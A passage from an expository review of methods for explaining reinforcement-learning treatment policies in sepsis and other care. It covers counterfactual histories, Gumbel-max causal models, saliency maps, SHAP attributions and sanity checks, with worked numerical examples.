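A year later, Gajcin and Dusparic (2023), in *RACCER*, replaced the distance between measurements with the path that leads from one state to the other. Their algorithm searches for a sequence of actions that would bring about a state in which the policy chooses the wanted action. It minimizes a weighted sum of three costs:

- the number of actions in the sequence
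- one minus the probability that the policy itself would choose those actions
- one minus the probability that the policy chooses the wanted action at the end of the sequence

The second cost keeps the explanation representative of the policy, since a path the policy would never take is weak evidence of how the policy behaves. The third cost is needed because the same actions can lead to different states. To estimate this cost, the algorithm runs each sequence ten times in a simulator and counts how often the desired action follows.

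For the man with pneumonia, the search might find that two more steps of norepinephrine would bring him to a state in which the program recommends reducing the dose. If the policy would choose those steps with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the second cost is 1 − (0.9 × 0.8), or 0.28. If six of the ten simulated courses ended with that recommendation, the third cost is 1 − 0.6, or 0.4. Ten courses give only a rough estimate, because six successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%.

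This kind of explanation shows what has to happen later for the advice to change, which the doctor could use to plan the next eight hours. Every state in it is reachable by construction, at least in the simulator.

Gajcin and Dusparic tested the algorithm on two small grid games. It outperformed an image-based method on the measures they had designed, and in a user study it was better at helping people understand and predict the agent's behaviour. The rules of a game are known, but a hospital would have to estimate transition probabilities from records. Errors in those estimates, including those caused by confounding by indication, would carry over into the search.

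### Asking what would have happened to one patient

A court in a malpractice case may have to decide whether a patient would have lived if the doctor had not made an error. Oberst and Sontag (2019) start from such cases in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*. They concede that nobody can know the answer, because the patient cannot be treated again from the same point. They then work out the assumptions needed to estimate it.

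A Q-value can't settle whether the other treatment would have saved this patient, because it is a prediction averaged over all patients in a state, and the court also knows that he died. His death is evidence about his condition, since his infection may have been unusually aggressive, in which case the other treatment might have failed too.

A structural causal model gives such unrecorded facts a place in the calculation. It computes the next state as

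S′ = g(S, A, U)

where S is the current state, A is the treatment, and U stands for everything else that affected the outcome, from the strain of bacteria to chance. Once all three are fixed, only one outcome is possible. The history counterfactual then follows in three steps:

1. Work out which values of U are compatible with what happened to the patient.
2. Replace the treatment he received with the alternative.
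3. Run the model again with the same values of U.

An ordinary simulation draws a new U every time, so it forecasts how similar patients would do. It may even show the man surviving on the treatment he actually received, although he died.

Choosing g is the hard part. Hospital records can show how often each treatment leads to each outcome, but many functions g reproduce those frequencies while giving different counterfactual outcomes for individual patients.

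### From 25% to 100%

Suppose 60% of patients in some state survive under treatment A and 70% under treatment B. A patient received A and died. What is the chance that he would have lived under B?

Let x be the share of all patients who would survive under either treatment. Then 60% − x would survive only under A, 70% − x only under B, and the remaining x − 30% under neither. No share can be negative, so x must be between 30% and 60%. The patients who die under A are 40% of the total, and those among them who would have lived under B are the 70% − x. The chance is therefore

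(70% − x) / 40%

which is 25% if x is 60% and 100% if x is 30%.

| Patients who would survive | x = 60% | x = 42% | x = 30% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| under both treatments | 60% | 42% | 30% |
| only under A | 0% | 18% | 30% |
| only under B | 10% | 28% | 40% |
| under neither | 30% | 12% | 0% |
| Chance that a patient who died under A would have lived under B | 25% | 70% | 100% |

In all three columns, 60% of patients survive under A and 70% under B. In the first, B saves everyone whom A saves and a few more. In the middle column, we assume that a patient's outcome under A is unrelated to his outcome under B, so a patient who died under A would have had a 70% chance of surviving under B, the same chance a doctor would have quoted before treatment. In the last, the treatments suit different people, and everyone who dies under one would have lived under the other. Civil courts commonly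 ask whether the patient would more likely than not have survived, and the records here are consistent with either answer.

### How the Gumbel-max model picks an answer

Oberst and Sontag choose among the possible functions with a construction called the Gumbel-max model. The model gives each possible outcome a score, which is the logarithm of the outcome's probability plus its own random number g = −log(−log u), where u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The outcome with the highest score happens. Over many patients, each outcome occurs at a rate that matches its probability.

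The random numbers serve as U. For the patient who died, the model draws sets of random numbers and keeps those under which he dies with treatment A. It then replaces the probabilities under A with those under B, leaves the random numbers alone, and sees which outcome scores higher. In one such draw, death might get 1.0 and survival 0.3:

| | Score under A | Score under B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Death | log 0.4 + 1.0 = 0.08 | log 0.3 + 1.0 = −0.20 |
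| Survival | log 0.6 + 0.3 = −0.21 | log 0.7 + 0.3 = −0.06 |
| Outcome | dies | lives |

If the random number for death were 1.5 instead of 1.0, he would die under both A and B. He dies under A if death's random number exceeds survival's by more than 0.41, and under B if the difference is more than 0.85. In a quarter of the draws in which he dies under A, the difference is between 0.41 and 0.85, so under the model a patient who died under A would have had a 25% chance of surviving under B.

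This is the lowest value the data allow. It results from a property that Oberst and Sontag call counterfactual stability: a patient's outcome can change only to one whose probability the new treatment multiplies by a larger factor than it does the original outcome's. Switching from A to B multiplies the probability of survival by about 1.17 and the probability of death by 0.75, so a patient who survived under A can't die under B. No patients therefore fall in the "only under A" row of the first table, which leaves only the table's first column. With two outcomes, counterfactual stability implies monotonicity, an older assumption that epidemiologists have used for the same purpose.

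The assumption is less familiar when there are many possible next states, as there are in any sepsis model. Oberst and Sontag give an example with four, whose probabilities are 25%, 25%, 30% and 20% under the treatment given and 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% under the alternative. The patient moved to the second state. One function that fits these probabilities implies that he would have moved to the third state under the alternative, and another implies that he would have moved to the fourth. Stability excludes the third, because the alternative makes it less likely while leaving the second as likely as before. That seems reasonable, but no data could confirm it. Oberst and Sontag know of no other model that satisfies stability and can also reproduce any set of probabilities, though they haven't proved that none exists.

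Monotonicity is hard to defend in sepsis. It would mean the treatment that works better on average never kills anyone whom the other would have saved. Fluid can overload the lungs, and vasopressors can cut blood flow to the fingers or the gut, so each probably harms some patients who would have done well on the other.

### What more data can narrow

Larger databases give more precise estimates of the 60% and the 70%, but they don't narrow the range between 25% and 100%. A randomised trial doesn't narrow it either. It would remove the confounding that may distort both survival rates in hospital records, but each participant still receives only one treatment, so researchers never observe the same person's outcome under both. Crossover trials, which give each participant the two treatments in turn, come closer to this for a chronic condition such as asthma, provided that the patient hasn't changed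 in between, but they can't help when the outcome is death.

Better measurements before treatment can narrow the range. If survival is a under A and b under B, the chance that a patient who died under A would have lived under B lies between (b − a)/(1 − a), or zero if that is negative, and b/(1 − a), or one if that is larger. Suppose a blood test divides the patients into two equal halves:

| Test result | Survival under A | Survival under B | Chance that a patient who died under A would have lived under B |
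| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Favourable | 90% | 95% | 50% to 100% |
| Unfavourable | 30% | 45% | 21% to 64% |

The average survival rates are still 60% and 70%, but for a patient with an unfavourable result, the upper limit has fallen from 100% to 64%. The better a test predicts outcomes, the narrower the range tends to be. It would shrink to a single value if the measurements determined what happens under each treatment, which measurements in sepsis are far from doing.

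Data can disprove monotonicity, though they can't prove it. Suppose another test splits the patients into a half with survival rates of 80% under A and 70% under B, and a half with rates of 40% and 70%. The averages are again 60% and 70%. In the first half A is better, so some patients would survive only under A, and the first column of the earlier table can't be correct. The Gumbel-max model, applied to each half separately, now gives a patient who died under A a 0% or a 50% chance of survival under B, depending on his test result. Averaged over all the deaths under A, the chance is 37.5%, compared with 25% from the same model without the test. The model's estimate for a patient therefore depends partly on how finely the developers have divided the states.

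### Changing a few decisions in a patient's record

Oberst and Sontag's method shows how a past patient would have fared under a given policy. A doctor reviewing a case may prefer to know which of her own decisions mattered most. Few researchers have worked on this question. Saulières counts six papers that compare a sequence of decisions with a counterfactual one.

Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, look for the best alternative course of treatment that differs from the real one in at most k actions. They use the Gumbel-max model to estimate, for every step of the patient's record, the probability P that he would have moved from any state s to any state s′ under any action. An algorithm then works backwards from the end. Let h(s, r, c) be the highest total reward that the patient could expect over the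 last r steps, starting in state s with c changes still available. It is the larger of two quantities:

- keep the real action: R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · h(s′, r − 1, c), where a is the action the clinician took
- use up a change: the maximum over all other actions a′ of R(s, a′) + Σ P(s′ | s, a′) · h(s′, r − 1, c − 1)

Tsirtsis and colleagues prove that this procedure always finds the best expected result. Since U is not known exactly, the procedure outputs instructions for every state the patient might have entered, and these can produce several alternative courses of treatment for one patient.

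Tsirtsis and colleagues tested the method on data from a psychotherapy trial for mild to moderate depression, covering 73 patients who had attended between 10 and 20 weekly sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy. The state was one of five levels of severity, taken from a questionnaire, and the action was the theme of the session, chosen from 11. With up to three session themes changed per patient, the counterfactual improvement was modest for most patients and exceeded 3% for only a fifth. The researchers conclude that most therapists chose almost optimally.

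For one patient, the expected improvement was 9.5%. The algorithm changed sessions 10, 13 and 16 most often, replacing work on the patient's thoughts (cognitive restructuring) with work on daily activities (behavioural activation). The patient had begun to get worse at session 10, after an early recovery. One of the psychologists who had run the trial found the advice sensible, since restructuring is very hard for people with severe symptoms.

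Her opinion is encouraging, but it concerns one patient, and the estimates rest on little data. The 73 patients provide at most 1,387 transitions, or about 25 for each of the 55 combinations of severity and theme. As with rarely used treatments in sepsis, some of the chosen changes may look good only by chance. The algorithm also can't do worse than the real course by its own estimate, because it can always leave the record unchanged. An estimated improvement is therefore not evidence that the therapist made a mistake, and Tsirtsis and colleagues warn against reading their results as signs of malpractice.

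### Sepsis patients with continuous measurements

Two years later, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2023), in *Finding Counterfactually Optimal Action Sequences in Continuous State Spaces*, extended the method to measurements that can take any value and tested it on sepsis. Their model predicts each measurement as

next value = h(s, a) + φ(s, a) · u

where h is the expected value, φ is the usual spread around it, and u is how far above or below expectation this patient was. Suppose the model expects a pressure of 66 after fluid, with a spread of 4, and the man's pressure was 62. His u is −1. If it expects 72 after norepinephrine, with a spread of 3, his counterfactual pressure is 72 − 3, or 69. There is no range of possible answers because the observed pressure determines u exactly.

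That precision comes from an assumption similar to monotonicity, that a patient who did worse than expected on fluid would have done worse than expected on norepinephrine by the same number of spreads. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez prove that, within a certain class of models in which each measurement has its own u, all models that fit the data equally well give the same counterfactuals. They point out that this fails for broader classes, and data on one treatment per patient can't show which class is right. Like the earlier papers, theirs assumes that no unrecorded factor influenced both treatment and outcome.

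Every sequence of treatments leads to its own set of continuous states, which makes the search much harder than before. With 25 treatments, 12 steps and three changes, there are more than 3 million sequences. The researchers use A*, an algorithm that explores the most promising sequences first, judging each by an upper limit on what it could still achieve. A* is guaranteed to find the best sequence, and in that example it did about as much work as checking 7,355 of them.

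The test used 15,992 patients from MIMIC-III with records of 10 to 20 four-hour steps, and the same 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor as the AI Clinician. The aim was to reduce the sum of each patient's SOFA scores, a standard measure of organ failure. With three changes to the treatment, the median reduction was 5%. For a patient with an average score of 8, that is 0.4 points per step. The reduction was at least 15% in 176 patients, about 1%. The paper describes one of them, whose score would have been 19.9% lower with more fluid early on and vasopressors in place of some of the later fluid.

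Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez took the small median to mean that most treatment was close to optimal. It could equally mean that the model had learned little about what treatment does. Park and colleagues found that knowing the doses barely improved predictions of how ill patients would be hours later, and a model in which doses hardly matter will show little benefit from changing them. The SOFA score is also an awkward target because it counts vasopressor doses as a sign of circulatory failure, so a change of drug can alter the score without altering the patient's condition.

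More recent work on insulin avoids causal models. Dong, Zhang and Feng (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning*, search for small changes to the doses a patient received that would have kept blood sugar nearer its target. They add up the relative change in every dose and subtract a multiple of that sum from the reward. A doctor can fix some doses in advance, such as 0.03 units whenever blood sugar is below 100 mg/dL. In their example, small changes over an hour raise the total reward from 12.8 to 13.7.

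The method trains a new policy in a diabetes simulator that draws fresh random events for each run, so a better result may come partly from luck. Dong and colleagues count a success if at least one of several generated courses beats the original. If each repeat of the original policy had an even chance of doing better, at least one of ten repeats would do so 99.9% of the time. Dong and colleagues do compare their method with repeats of the original policy. The comparison shows how much luck contributes on average, but it can't separate the effect of luck from that of treatment in a single patient's explanation.

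### At the bedside and in case review

A history counterfactual is of little use to the doctor while she is treating the man with pneumonia. She could ask what would have happened if she had started norepinephrine six hours ago, but she has to decide what to do now. In these models, the values of U at different steps are independent, so inferences about his first six hours have no bearing on his next four. But doctors often suspect that a patient whose blood pressure hardly rose after two litres of fluid will not respond to a third. For a model to use that information, developers would have to include the earlier response in the state, and an ordinary Q-value would then reflect it.

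After the patient has died or recovered, the doctor has time to read the chart and question the model's account. Oberst and Sontag demonstrate this kind of review with a sepsis simulator, where they knew the truth. They generated records of 1,000 patients treated by a nearly optimal policy, hid diabetes and blood glucose, and learned a new policy from the remaining data. Weighted importance sampling and simulation from the learned model both gave the new policy a higher estimated value than the old one, although it was much worse. The average over the counterfactual histories overestimated the new policy just as much.

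The individual histories, however, exposed the error. About 10% of the patients had died but, according to the model, would probably have lived under the new policy. In one such case, the policy would have stopped all treatment, and the model predicted a quick discharge, when the patient's glucose was dangerously low. The model didn't include glucose, but a doctor reviewing the full chart could see it. The counterfactual was false but useful, because it showed the reviewer where to look. Counterfactuals can serve this purpose even if the Gumbel-max assumption is false, though a different assumption might have selected different patients.

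Counterfactual courses can make a doctor's decision look worse in review than it was, because the search for the best alternative uses information about how the patient reacted at every step, including those after the decision. If the patient's blood pressure collapsed at midnight for no foreseeable reason, the search may use one of its three changes to add a vasopressor at eight o'clock, when the doctor had no reason to give one. A reviewer who wants to judge the decision should compare it with what a policy would have recommended from the information available at eight, and use the hindsight search only to find cases worth discussing.

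## Saliency and feature attribution

A feature-attribution chart for the man with pneumonia might show a long bar for lactate, a shorter one for blood pressure and a very short one for age. The doctor can read it in seconds, and developers can draw one for almost any model. But a treatment policy has several outputs, and each produces a different chart for the same patient.

### Gradients and perturbations

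Gradient saliency is the simplest method. The score of input i is the slope of the output with respect to that input:

saliency of input i = ∂f(x) / ∂xᵢ

For a linear model, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the scores are the weights w₁ and w₂. To calculate the scores, developers need access to the inside of the model, and its output has to change smoothly with its inputs. The method therefore doesn't work for the AI Clinician, which sorts patients into 750 groups. A tiny change in lactate almost always leaves a patient in the same group, so the slope is zero almost everywhere.

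Slopes also depend on units. Suppose the Q-value for norepinephrine falls by 6 points when lactate rises by 1 mmol/L, and rises by 0.5 points when blood pressure rises by 1 mmHg. Lactate appears twelve times as important. But some laboratories report lactate in mg/dL, and 1 mmol/L is about 9 mg/dL. In those units, the lactate slope is about 0.67 points, only about a third larger than the blood pressure slope. Dividing each variable by its typical spread removes this dependence on units.

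Another objection comes from Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*. Following a gradient tends to lead away from realistic inputs, so the score may describe how a network treats images it would never see. They instead blur a small patch of a video game's screen and measure how much the program's output changes. With s for the original state and s′ for the altered one, they calculate one score for the policy and one for the value:

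S_policy = ½ · Σ ( u(s, a) − u(s′, a) )², summed over all actions a

S_value = ½ · ( V(s) − V(s′) )²

Here u(s, a) is the network's raw score for an action, before it converts the scores into probabilities. To use this perturbation method, developers only have to rerun the model on each altered input and read its scores, without calculating slopes.

Blurring part of an image makes the program less certain where the ball is without adding new information. A single lactate reading can't be blurred, so developers usually have to replace it with another number. If they use a normal value, the policy treats it as a sign of good circulation rather than as a missing reading. Greydanus and colleagues raise the same objection to covering part of an image with a grey square, which may add colours and edges that a network treats as evidence.

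### A high lactate with no effect on the choice

A small invented policy shows how an attribution chart can be correct and still mislead. It knows two facts about each patient: whether lactate is high (L is 1 or 0) and whether the patient is overloaded with fluid (C is 1 or 0). The Q-values are survival probabilities:

Q(fluids) = 0.70 − 0.30L

Q(vasopressor) = 0.68 − 0.30L + 0.05C

For a patient with fluid overload and a high lactate, the vasopressor has a value of 0.43 and fluids have a value of 0.40, so the policy recommends the vasopressor. The high lactate lowers both values by 0.30, because patients with poor circulation do worse on either treatment, so it doesn't affect the choice. The policy recommends the vasopressor for all patients with fluid overload and fluids for everyone else.

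Perturbation saliency for the value assigns nearly all the importance to lactate. Changing L to 0 raises the patient's value from 0.43 to 0.73, for a score of 0.045. Changing C to 0 lowers it from 0.43 to 0.40, for a score of 0.00045, a hundredth as much. These scores correctly describe what affects the patient's prospects, but they would give a doctor the wrong explanation for why the program recommends a vasopressor.

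The policy score can fail in the same way. If a network used these two Q-values as its raw action scores, the policy score would be 0.09 for lactate and 0.00125 for overload. But changing lactate shifts both raw scores by the same amount, which leaves the action probabilities unchanged, so a policy score based on probabilities would be zero for lactate. Greydanus and colleagues chose the raw scores because they produced sharper maps.

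### Scores for one action

Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, found this problem in chess. In one position, the chess engine Stockfish makes a bishop move that traps two enemy pieces. White's queen has no part in the trap, but earlier saliency methods highlight it because removing a queen makes every move worse. Their own method, SARFA, looks for inputs that favour the chosen action in particular. It needs only the Q-value of every action, before and after a perturbation, and has three steps:

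1. Convert the Q-values into relative preferences, P(s, a) = exp Q(s, a) / Σ exp Q(s, b), summed over all actions b. Let Δp be the drop in the chosen action's preference when the input is altered.
2. Leave out the chosen action, convert the rest in the same way, and measure how far their preferences shift among themselves. With D for this shift (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), let K = 1 / (1 + D).
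3. The score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2KΔp / (K + Δp).

In the example above, lactate gets a score of zero because it shifts both Q-values equally, which makes Δp zero. Overload gets a positive score, so SARFA ranks the two inputs correctly.

The size of the score is harder to interpret because it depends on the scale of the reward. With survival probabilities as Q-values, removing the overload lowers the preference for the vasopressor from 0.507 to 0.495, and the score is about 0.02. On the AI Clinician's 200-point scale, the same policy has a Q-value gap of 6 points and a score of 0.99, so a doctor would see a nearly full bar on a chart instead of a very short one.

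SARFA's second step suits chess better than treatment. It lowers the score of an input that changes the ranking of the other actions, on the assumption that such an input isn't relevant to the chosen action. But if a weak heart makes fluid dangerous and leaves norepinephrine as good as before, the weak heart is the reason for choosing norepinephrine over fluid, and SARFA would lower its score.

Puri and colleagues tested the maps on forty club-level chess players, who solved fifteen puzzles with or without one:

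| Map shown | Puzzles solved | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 57% | 78 seconds |
| SARFA | 72% | 67 seconds |
| Greydanus and colleagues' method | 41% | 71 seconds |
| Change in the chosen move's Q-value | 25% | 102 seconds |

Players did worse with either of the older maps than with no map. (The paper's text describes the last map as marginally better than none, but its figures contradict this.) SARFA helped partly because each puzzle has one right move, which the engine has found, so a map of the pieces involved is a hint. In sepsis, nobody knows whether the recommended treatment is right, so a map that leads a doctor towards it could do harm.

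### Shapley values for different outputs

SHAP applies the Shapley value, which averages an input's contribution over every order in which the inputs could become known. For n inputs, the contribution of input i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! · (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] · ( v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) )

The sum runs over every set C of the other inputs, |C| is the number of inputs in the set, and v(C) is the model's output when only those inputs are given. Since a model can't run with missing inputs, SHAP fills them in with values from other patients and averages the resulting outputs. It therefore needs a model that developers can run repeatedly and a collection of patient records, but no access to the model's internals. The AI Clinician's 48 variables form about 281 trillion sets, so developers sample them.

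The function v can be any number that the developers choose. Suppose that half of all patients have a high lactate, half are overloaded, and the two are unrelated. For the patient with both, five choices of v give these charts:

| Output explained | No inputs known | This patient | Lactate | Overload |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q-value of the vasopressor | 0.555 | 0.430 | −0.150 | +0.025 |
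| Q-value of fluids | 0.550 | 0.400 | −0.150 | 0 |
| Gap between the two | 0.005 | 0.030 | 0 | +0.025 |
| Probability of choosing the vasopressor | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Membership of the group "high lactate, overloaded" | 0.25 | 1 | +0.375 | +0.375 |

All five rows are correct. The first gives lactate six times the attribution of overload, and a doctor could easily read lactate's negative bar as a reason not to give the vasopressor. The last gives the two equal attribution. Only the rows for the gap and the probability show that the choice depends on overload alone.

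The probability row is the most direct explanation of why the policy chose this treatment, but it doesn't show how close the decision was. A policy that always takes the action with the highest Q-value gives each action a probability of 0 or 1, so its bars would be the same if the vasopressor led by 0.30 instead of 0.03. The gap row keeps that information. It also requires no new SHAP calculations, because Shapley values are linear, which means that the chart for a difference between two outputs is the difference between their charts. The first three rows of the table confirm this. Linearity is one of the four axioms in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025). A developer who has a SHAP chart for each of the AI Clinician's 25 treatments can subtract any two. The doctor has to specify the alternative, since there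 are 24 possible gaps and each may have different bars.

Beechey and colleagues complain that earlier applications of Shapley values to reinforcement learning often do not make clear which output they explain. A caption that names the output, such as "gap between norepinephrine and more fluid, in percentage points of survival", would easily fix this.

### How the AI Clinician Explorer's chart was computed

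The best-known attribution chart for a sepsis policy explains group membership, as in the last row of the table. It comes from the AI Clinician Explorer, the interface that *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* built around its retrained AI Clinician. The researchers used standard tools because they judged that methods designed for reinforcement learning would need either a different kind of training or an accurate model of how patients change. For each of the 750 groups, they trained a classifier with XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, to predict whether a patient belonged to the group. They then used SHAP to find the variables that most often placed patients there. The chart in the clinician study showed the top five variables and how far each was from the average.

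Such a chart shows the doctor that the program put her patient in a group with low blood pressure and high lactate. The program then looks up the drug for that group in its table of Q-values, but the chart contains nothing about this step. If two neighbouring groups differed mainly in heart rate but had the same recommended treatment, heart rate would top the chart even though it made no difference to the recommendation. Clinicians in the study rated the recommendations as more useful with this chart than as text alone, but their ratings can't make up for the missing step.

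The team notes that the choice of technique can change the conclusions a reader draws from such charts. It preferred XGBoost with SHAP because the results were shorter and more clinically sensible than those from other classifiers and importance measures. That is a reasonable basis for designing a screen, but it is risky when the aim is to find out what a model does, because if the grouping depended on something odd, the charts that showed it would have looked the least sensible.

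The AI Clinician doesn't need a classifier for this purpose. It assigns each patient to the group with the nearest centre, and the squared distance to a centre is a sum with one term per variable. A developer could find the nearest group with a different recommendation and list how much each variable contributes to the patient being closer to their own group. These contributions would add up exactly to the difference between the two squared distances, and they would relate to a boundary where the recommended treatment changes.

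### Correlated and imputed measurements

Lactate and overload were unrelated in the invented policy, but most measurements in intensive care are related, and SHAP ignores this when it fills in unknown inputs. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, point out that researchers who applied the SHAP software to policies implicitly assumed that the inputs were independent. The software may combine one patient's pressure of 45 with another's normal lactate and urine output, and score the policy's response to a patient who is very unlikely to exist.

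The alternative is to fill in unknown inputs only from patients who match on the known ones. This avoids impossible patients but can give credit to an input that the policy never uses. Suppose a policy gives a vasopressor whenever blood pressure is low and ignores lactate. Half of patients have low pressure, half have high lactate, and the two agree in 80% of patients. For a patient with both:

| Unknown inputs filled in from | Blood pressure | Lactate |
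| --- | --- | --- |
| all patients | +0.50 | 0 |
| matching patients | +0.35 | +0.15 |

In the second row, lactate gets credit because it helps to predict the recommendation, which is also why it may appear in a surrogate tree. A doctor who corrected a faulty lactate reading would be surprised that the advice stayed the same. Each row is correct by its own definition, so a chart should state which definition it uses.

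Missing measurements cause a related problem. Laboratory tests are less frequent than blood pressure readings, so developers have to fill the gaps, for instance with the last known value or an estimate from other variables. The screen may then show a long bar for lactate even though nobody has measured lactate since the morning. If the software estimated the lactate value from blood pressure, the bar actually shows the influence of blood pressure.

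Developers can correct this by treating the step that estimates missing values as part of the model they explain. For a linear model, a chart might show attributions of −0.10 for an estimated lactate and −0.05 for blood pressure. If the lactate was estimated as a linear function of blood pressure alone, recalculating the chart from the measurements staff took would give blood pressure −0.15 and remove lactate.

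### Inputs that record earlier treatment

Like a surrogate tree, an attribution chart may show only that the program recommends fluid because the patient has been getting fluid. The clearest example comes from COOL-MC, the tool Gross uses to check sepsis policies.

Gross trained a neural network on a public benchmark made from about 17,000 patient records in MIMIC-III. The benchmark has 716 clinical states, each described by 47 variables, and the same 25 treatment combinations as the AI Clinician. Because it specifies every transition probability, a program called a model checker can calculate the consequences of a policy exactly. In the benchmark, the lowest survival rate a policy can produce is 63.3% and the highest is 87.5%, which the network reached.

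COOL-MC measured the importance of each input in two ways. Pruning cuts an input's connections to the network, and the model checker then recalculates survival. Permutation swaps an input's values among the states and measures how much the choice of action changes. The amount of fluid given in the previous four hours was the most important input by both measures, and permutation ranked it first in 93.4% of states. Gross concludes that the network may have learned to continue or adjust the last dose instead of responding to the patient's condition, a weakness that its perfect survival score did not reveal.

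Alternatively, the network may have relied on the previous fluid dose simply because it was a convenient way to tell the benchmark's 716 states apart. Each state is a fixed set of average measurements, and the network only had to recognise these sets to score perfectly. It was first trained to imitate the benchmark's best policy, and in later training a safety layer replaced every inferior choice with an optimal one. A second network could choose the same treatment in all 716 states and rely on quite different variables. Swapping values also creates patients that the benchmark doesn't contain, so the ranking depends partly on how the network responds to inputs it wasn't trained on. Under either explanation, the ranking is a reason not to trust this network with real patients.

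Unlike a chart for one patient, the formal checking covers the whole course of treatment across patients. It shows that 21.6% of patients survive without the policy ever treating them, and that 54.1% at some point receive the maximum fluid dose with no vasopressor. COOL-MC can also label each state with its most important input and calculate how often patients reach states with a given label. The only result of this kind is that every patient reaches at least one state in which the previous fluid dose ranks first. This is weak evidence, because the previous fluid dose ranks first in 93.4% of states. It would be more useful to calculate how often a patient in shock receives a dose that depends mainly on the previous one.

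The checking was also meant to save work by covering only the states that a policy reaches. Here the policy reached every state, although the number of transitions fell from 112,821 to 35,045.

### Effects that appear several steps later

An input can matter to a patient's treatment without affecting the current decision. The man's kidney function might make no difference to whether he should start norepinephrine now, yet determine how much fluid he can tolerate tonight. A chart for the current action would then show no bar for kidney function, while a chart for the Q-value probably would, because the Q-value covers the rest of his stay. But that bar would combine the effect of kidney function on later decisions with the worse outcomes of patients whose kidneys are failing.

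In their 2023 paper, Beechey and colleagues use two games to show that a chart of feature contributions to the value can't separate a feature's effect on the value from its effect on the choice of move. In a small grid where the best move is always north, the squares have values of 8 or 9 depending on the row. Shapley values for the Q-value give the row a contribution of −0.5 on the lower squares, though knowing the row would never change a move, as in the lactate example. In noughts and crosses, a program that plays perfectly against a perfect opponent always draws, so every position has a value of zero. The chart therefore gives every square a contribution of zero, even when the program must block the opponent from completing a line of three.

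Both failures occur because the calculation hides an input from the prediction but not from the policy. The prediction is still for a policy that acts on every input. Beechey and colleagues propose hiding the input from the policy as well and measuring how its actual performance changes. In the grid, their framework, Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning (SVERL), gives the row a value of zero.

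If fluid overload were hidden from the policy for the patient with a high lactate and fluid overload, the policy would act as it does on average over patients with and without overload, and choose the vasopressor half the time. His expected survival would be the average of 0.43 and 0.40, or 0.415. Including the overload raises it to 0.43, so overload contributes +0.015. Lactate contributes nothing, because hiding it changes neither the choice nor his expected survival.

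The 2025 paper turns this into three separate targets, which *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also uses:

- behaviour: the change in the probability of an action
- outcomes: the change in the return that the policy actually earns
- predictions: the change in the return that the value function predicts

A feature can affect which action a policy chooses without affecting the outcome. Beechey and colleagues describe a driver at a junction where left and right are equally short, who turns left on seeing a road sign and right otherwise. The sign explains the turn but has no effect on the length of the journey. A sepsis policy could likewise switch between two equally good treatments because of an irrelevant measurement. A doctor would want to know that the measurement doesn't affect the outcome as well as that it changes the recommendation. If she knew only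 that it changes the recommendation, she might think the measurement was important, and she wouldn't know that she could ignore the advice without worsening the patient's expected outcome.

Attributing outcomes is the hardest of the three in a hospital. Developers can hide an input from a game-playing program and let it play, but for a treatment policy they would have to estimate how patients would fare with inputs hidden from the policy. That estimate would rely on the same records, and have the same confounding, as any other off-policy evaluation. Gross's pruning does a rough version of this calculation by removing one input at a time and recalculating survival. If blood pressure and lactate carry the same information, removing either one may change nothing, so both would look unimportant. Calculating Shapley values also involves removing the two together.

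### Whether the maps reflect the model

A saliency map can look reasonable and have little to do with the model behind it. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed checking for this in image classifiers by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, all at once or layer by layer, and redrawing the map. The random network has learned nothing, so its map should look different. A second test, which *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) summarises, compares the original network's maps with those of a network trained on images with shuffled labels. Two popular methods, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, produced maps that hardly depended on the model or its training data.

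*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that a saliency method may fail a sanity check on one image task and pass it on another. In its tasks, each picture contains several objects and only one determines the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the right object, and its maps differed visibly from those of a random network. In general, though, nobody knows what the correct map is.

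A developer could run both tests on a sepsis policy by randomising the network's weights, and by shuffling survival and death among the patients and retraining. If lactate still ranked first, the chart would reflect the patient's data rather than what the policy had learned. Passing would prove little about the choice of treatment. In the lactate example, random weights would completely change the chart of the vasopressor's Q-value, but the original chart would still attribute most of that value to an input that doesn't affect the choice.

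Greydanus and colleagues ran a more direct test, in which they knew what the saliency maps should show. They added pixels to the screen that revealed an expert's most likely move and trained programs to imitate the expert. Those programs played as well as others trained with meaningless pixels, and the researchers couldn't tell them apart by watching. The saliency maps clearly showed which ones were using the hints. Of 31 students who watched one program of each type, 48% at first thought the one using the hints had the sounder strategy, but only 26% did after seeing the saliency maps. A hospital might use attribution in the same way to check whether a policy relies on something it shouldn't, such as the last dose.

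The results are worse when researchers use the maps to explain a strategy. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) searched 90 papers on reinforcement learning and found 46 claims based on saliency maps, including some based on attention weights. Only three of the claims came with any further experiment. Atrey and colleagues then tested three claims of their own by changing a game's state and letting the game redraw the screen, so that every altered picture was one the game could produce.

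In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, saliency maps highlight the gap that a skilled program opens in the wall, which suggests the program has learned to aim there. But when Atrey and colleagues moved the gap sideways or mirrored the whole scene, the highlighting didn't follow the gap. In Amidar, a maze game, measurements over 1,000 frames showed no meaningful relation between an enemy's distance from the player and its saliency, although nearby enemies had seemed to be highlighted.

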